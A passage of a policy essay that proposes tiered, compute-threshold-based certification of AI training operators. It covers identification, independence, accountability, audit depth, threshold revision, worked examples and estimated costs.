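An earlier proposal on an online forum also has two thresholds, but gives no figures for them. Above the first, inspectors must monitor the run and can pause it. Above the second, training is forbidden unless both a large majority of an expert board and every participating government approve an exception. Inspectors get a fixed share of the run's compute for their own tests. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise suggests international standards above one amount of computation and a hard limit at a larger one.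 According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws and other high-profile proposals.

Neither the treaty's articles on training and chips nor the forum proposal sets the three requirements for operators. The treaty creates a register of chip clusters, which goes to the technical body and does not record who owns an operator. The forum proposal explicitly leaves registration and licensing for later. Both include safeguards for the independence of inspectors, and the forum proposal excludes anyone with a past or present conflict of interest, but a company could still train in its own data centre under either plan. Operators would be accountable to governments and experts, with no direct role for the public.

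### An illustrative scheme

The table below is an illustration, not law. It combines the requirements from earlier sections with the compute thresholds that the EU and the American states already use. "AAL" stands for AI Assurance Level, which grades how deep an audit goes, and "the five measures" are the parts of the independence test.

| Level and training compute (FLOP) | Identification | Independence | Accountability | Depth of checking |
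|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exempt**, below 10²³ | Voluntary entry in the public register | No duty | No duty | None |
| **Registered**, from 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Public entry naming the operator, the people who control it and whoever can halt the run | Operator publishes the five measures; no limits apply | Operator gives public reasons for starting the run and for releasing the model, and replies to objections | Registrar reads the documents and inspects one operator in ten at random |
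| **Certified**, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Same entry, with ownership confirmed from share and bank records | No compute provider may hold over 10% of votes, or verify the run if it holds over 5% of the operator's value; the other measures stay public | Regulator approves the start and the release; operator rehearses a halt | Outside audit at AAL-1 |
| **Fully certified**, above 10²⁶ | Same entry, with payments for the run traced to their source | All five limits apply, or the certificate says "integrated" and the regulator assigns a verifier | Regulator also applies risk limits that a citizens' panel helped to set | Outside audit at AAL-2, and at AAL-3 once auditors can do it |

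A regulator could move a model to a higher level if it turned out to be unusually capable, or if the operator trained it on data as sensitive as DNA sequences.

### Why the levels begin where they do

Registration could begin at 10²³ FLOP, rather than at 10²², where the treaty's monitoring begins. The computing for a 10²² FLOP run costs about $19,000 at current prices, which a university group can afford. The treaty aims to halt progress, so it has to cover small runs to detect forbidden research, but a register is only meant to identify the people behind large runs. At 10²³ FLOP, an operator that offers its model in Europe must already prepare a summary of its training data, so registering would add little work.

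Requirements increase most at 10²⁵ FLOP, where an operator first needs permission. Waiting until 10²⁶, the American figure, would be easier on start-ups, but a scheme whose first binding duties began there could miss much of the frontier. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The independence requirements tighten more slowly than the others because an operator can correct a register entry in an afternoon but may need years to replace an investor. When a run costs a few million dollars, a cloud company may be the only investor willing to pay for it, and a strict limit could prevent the run. The limits are currently informed guesses. Publishing the five measures at the registered level is a small burden on the operator, and it gives the regulator several years of figures from real companies before it enforces any limits.

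At the certified level, the scheme restricts only the arrangements that would be hardest to undo later. A company can more easily refuse to give investors votes in its first funding round than buy those votes back in its fifth, and no young company needs its landlord to inspect it. An operator that can pay for more than 10²⁶ FLOP has more choice of investors and suppliers, so the remaining limits can apply above that threshold.

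The scheme's obvious weakness is that the "integrated" certificate treats operators unequally. A start-up that rents 60% of its computing from one cloud company breaks the limit on the largest provider's share, while a technology giant that supplies 100% of its own can continue under the integrated certificate. For fairness, the regulator would have to offer that certificate to both. Operators at the top level could then choose between independence and heavier checking. This would solve the problem of who measures computing use, but the parent company would still control the laboratory.

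### Declaring a run and crossing a line

Before training starts, the operator would declare low, middle and high estimates of its planned compute, and the high estimate would set the level. Since the European Commission tolerates an error of 30%, the high estimate should be at least 1.3 times the middle one. An operator whose middle estimate is above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore apply for certification. This also makes it less attractive to plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and hope it stays below 10²⁵.

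Operators of pooled runs should declare the number of tokens they plan to train on rather than an end date. When fewer participants than expected joined the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate steady for an extra 13,500 steps so that the run could still reach its planned number of tokens. The run took longer, but the planned compute stayed the same.

An operator would have to reach the next level before its run crossed the threshold. For example, an operator might plan a 100-day run of just under 10²⁵ FLOP and then decide to extend it. Applying for certification at 80% of the threshold would leave 20 days, but an AAL-1 audit takes between a few weeks and a few months. Applying at 50% would leave 50 days, so that is the latest sensible point to apply. An operator that reached the threshold without a certificate would save a checkpoint and pause the run until it was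 certified.

Under the treaty draft, the technical body would approve a set of minor modifications in advance, and the operator would only have to report them when it made them. A certificate could allow a lower learning rate or a replacement contributor on the same terms, but not a new source of data or a new holder of the key that stops the run.

### Adding up linked runs

An operator could avoid a level by dividing its work into smaller runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that developers may arrange their hardware to escape registration, and recommends countermeasures including forensic accounting and whistleblowing. The scheme would add runs together if the same people controlled them and one used the other's weights or outputs. Two companies with a common owner that each used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on successive stages of a model would need certification,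 because the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on model outputs, through synthetic data and distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. A distilled model may take few FLOP to train but get most of its ability from a teacher that took a hundred times as many. If the same operator trained the teacher, the teacher's compute should count too.

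Models that somebody else trained are harder to handle. The forum proposal would count all the compute in a model's history back to September 2021, including compute used to train the models that generated its training data. Under that rule, a student who spent an evening adapting Llama 2 70B would inherit about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP from Meta and have to register. If inherited compute never counted, an operator could take a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, improve it greatly with 3 × 10²⁴ more, and avoid certification.

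A compromise would count the inherited compute only if the operator added at least a tenth as much. The student would be exempt, and the operator in the second example, which added 15%, would need a certificate. The EU uses a threshold of one third to decide whether someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, but that threshold would exempt the second operator. The treaty draft supports the one-tenth threshold, since its ceiling for further training is a tenth of its ceiling for new models.

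### Revising the lines

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve, though estimates of how quickly this happens differ. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold would be ten times too high after about 25 months, compared with about 15 months at the sixfold rate mentioned earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators update their thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

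The number of models above each threshold will also grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Assessing 306 models would be a lot of work for a profession with a few hundred full-time assessors, but that figure may be too high because outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's compute. Certifying operators instead of models also reduces the work, since one company may train a dozen of these models.

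The two proposals differ on which way the thresholds should normally move. The forum proposal would raise them slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause, and lower them quickly after a discovery that makes training more efficient. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto, agreed to keep it.

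For certification, the regulator should review the thresholds every year and have the same 30-day power to lower one in an emergency. It should not raise them automatically. Daily increases suit a regime designed to relax its restrictions gradually, whereas this scheme never bans training at any size. If too many harmless models fell into the certified level, the regulator could raise that level's lower threshold after publishing the evidence. The registration threshold could stay at 10²³ much longer, because registering is such a small burden.

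A run already under way when the thresholds change would normally finish under the old ones. Otherwise, an operator could lose its permission partway through without having changed anything.

### A pooled run the size of Covenant-72B

At 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, this run would fall in the registered level, whichever counting method the regulator chose.

Based on public information, the run would fail the identification requirement because the operator's legal identity and owners are both unclear. The company could correct this by filing a company extract and a list of owners, and stating who could have halted the run.

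The run would pass on independence by disclosing that one network, Bittensor, recruited all the contributors, so the largest provider's share was arguably 100%. The scheme sets no limit on that share at this level, but contributors could have read about the dependence a year before Covenant AI and Bittensor fell out. On accountability, Covenant AI published a detailed report and its checkpoints. The scheme would also have required it to give its reasons before the run started and to reply to objections.

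A successor 21 times as large would have a much more serious problem. The certified level lets the regulator decide on release, but every Covenant-72B participant held the full weights and could have published them at any time. The regulator would have to treat the start of such a run as the model's release and decide without a finished model to test. To avoid this, the operator could vet its participants or divide the model among them, as Pluralis did. The scheme would therefore make it difficult to let anyone join a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a real drawback.

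### A public consortium at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose four universities and two national computing centres from different countries train a model together. One centre supplies 70% of the machines and the other supplies the rest, and each of the six members has one vote. The consortium would need certification.

It would first have to create a joint legal body, whose entry would name those who appoint the board.

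The consortium would then fail on independence because, with six equal votes, each computing centre has 16.7%, more than the 10% that any compute provider may hold. The limit suits a company with many shareholders better than a small consortium, but the concern behind it still applies, since a centre with most of the machines already has plenty of influence. The centres could give up their votes on training and release but keep control of their own machines' timetables. The universities supply no machines, so the limit doesn't apply to them. The 70% share would only have to be made public for this run, but it would break the limit that applies to runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

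The rehearsed halt might also go badly. If the consortium's rules require four members to agree before anyone can stop the run, a fault on a Saturday night could continue until Monday. The rules should let two or three named engineers pause the run without that agreement.

Legislators in the countries that fund the centres can question ministers about the project, but those ministries cannot also approve it. The consortium passes on accountability if an independent regulator approves the project instead. All the necessary changes are to the consortium's rules, so it can keep the same machines.

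### A company training at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its own cloud

This run belongs in the highest level. The company is easy to identify, and it passes if it names the people who control its votes as well as its shareholders.

It fails the independence limits completely because the compute provider owns the operator, pays its bills and supplies all its chips. The company would almost certainly apply for the integrated certificate. A verifier chosen by the regulator would then compare the usage records with the company's chip inventory.

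An internal safety committee, however strict, would not satisfy the accountability requirement, because the board that created it could abolish it. The company would pass only if the regulator could refuse a release under published risk limits and a court would enforce the refusal. Even a very careful company would therefore fail in a country where no official can lawfully refuse a release.

### What the checks would cost

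A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second takes about 69,000 hours to do 10²³ FLOP, which costs roughly $140,000 at $2 an hour. Current prices are higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $2.74 for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The table uses all three prices. The $5,000 for a registrar's check is an assumption, and the audit costs are the estimates given earlier for each assurance level.

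| Training compute (FLOP) | At $2 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | Cost of the check | Share of computing cost at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $140,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 | $5,000 | 2.6% |
| 4.8 × 10²³ | $670,000 | $910,000 | $1.2 million | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million | $300,000–600,000 | 1.6–3.2% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | $42 million | $57 million | $74 million | $300,000–600,000 | 0.5–1.1% |
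| 10²⁶ | $139 million | $190 million | $245 million | $1 million or more | 0.5% or more |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $278 million | $381 million | $490 million | $1 million or more | 0.3% or more |

An AAL-1 audit at 10²³ FLOP would cost between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much as the computing, which rules it out. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the audit would cost a few percent as much as the computing. If the price of computing halved, these ratios would double, and the regulator could respond by using the levy on large operators to pay for the smallest operators' audits.

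These figures understate the scheme's cost because they omit the operator's own staff time, which could easily cost as much as the auditor's fee. But they compare the fee only with the cost of computing for one successful run, and most operators spend a good deal more on failed experiments, data and salaries, so the fee is a smaller share of their total spending.

Delays would cost operators far more than audits. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days needs about 2,900 chips. If the operator had already rented them and had to wait 30 days for permission, the idle machines would cost $5.7 million, more than nine times the price of the most expensive AAL-1 audit. A start-up that could afford the audit could still be ruined by the wait. The operator should therefore be able to obtain its certificate before it signs a rental contract, and a regulator that misses its deadline should lose the power to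 delay the run. Rehearsing a halt would cost much less, because stopping those chips for two hours wastes about $16,000.

### Fixing duties by capability or company size

An alternative scheme would base requirements on what a model can do instead of on training FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Kaplan notes that pre-training loss helps forecast how capable a model will be after pre-training. This would give a regulator an early indication of the model's abilities, but not of what reinforcement learning adds.

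Under a capability rule, the operator of the Covenant-72B run would probably have had no duties, since the model was little better than one from 2023. That is arguably the right result for safety, although the public would still not know who owned the operator. The consortium would not find out which rules applied until it had spent its $57 million. The company would face the strictest duties, but only after training, when the model could already be stolen or cause trouble inside the company.

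A rule based on revenue would immediately cover the company but not the consortium, which sells nothing. It probably wouldn't cover Covenant AI's successors either, however large they became. Supporters could fairly reply that almost every run above 10²⁵ FLOP today belongs to a rich company.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, and the scheme uses them this way. The amount of compute determines which operators must register and which need permission to start training. Tests of the finished model can then move it up a level before release, although Kinniment and colleagues find such tests increasingly difficult to design. The tests could also move a weak model down a level, so that its operator avoids a long wait.

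An operator that moves up a level may not be able to meet the new requirements immediately. It might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, find that the model matched the best in the world, and then face all five independence limits. It could not replace its main cloud company in a month. The regulator could let it release the model under the integrated certificate, with the heavier checks, and give it until its next large run to either meet the limits or remain integrated.
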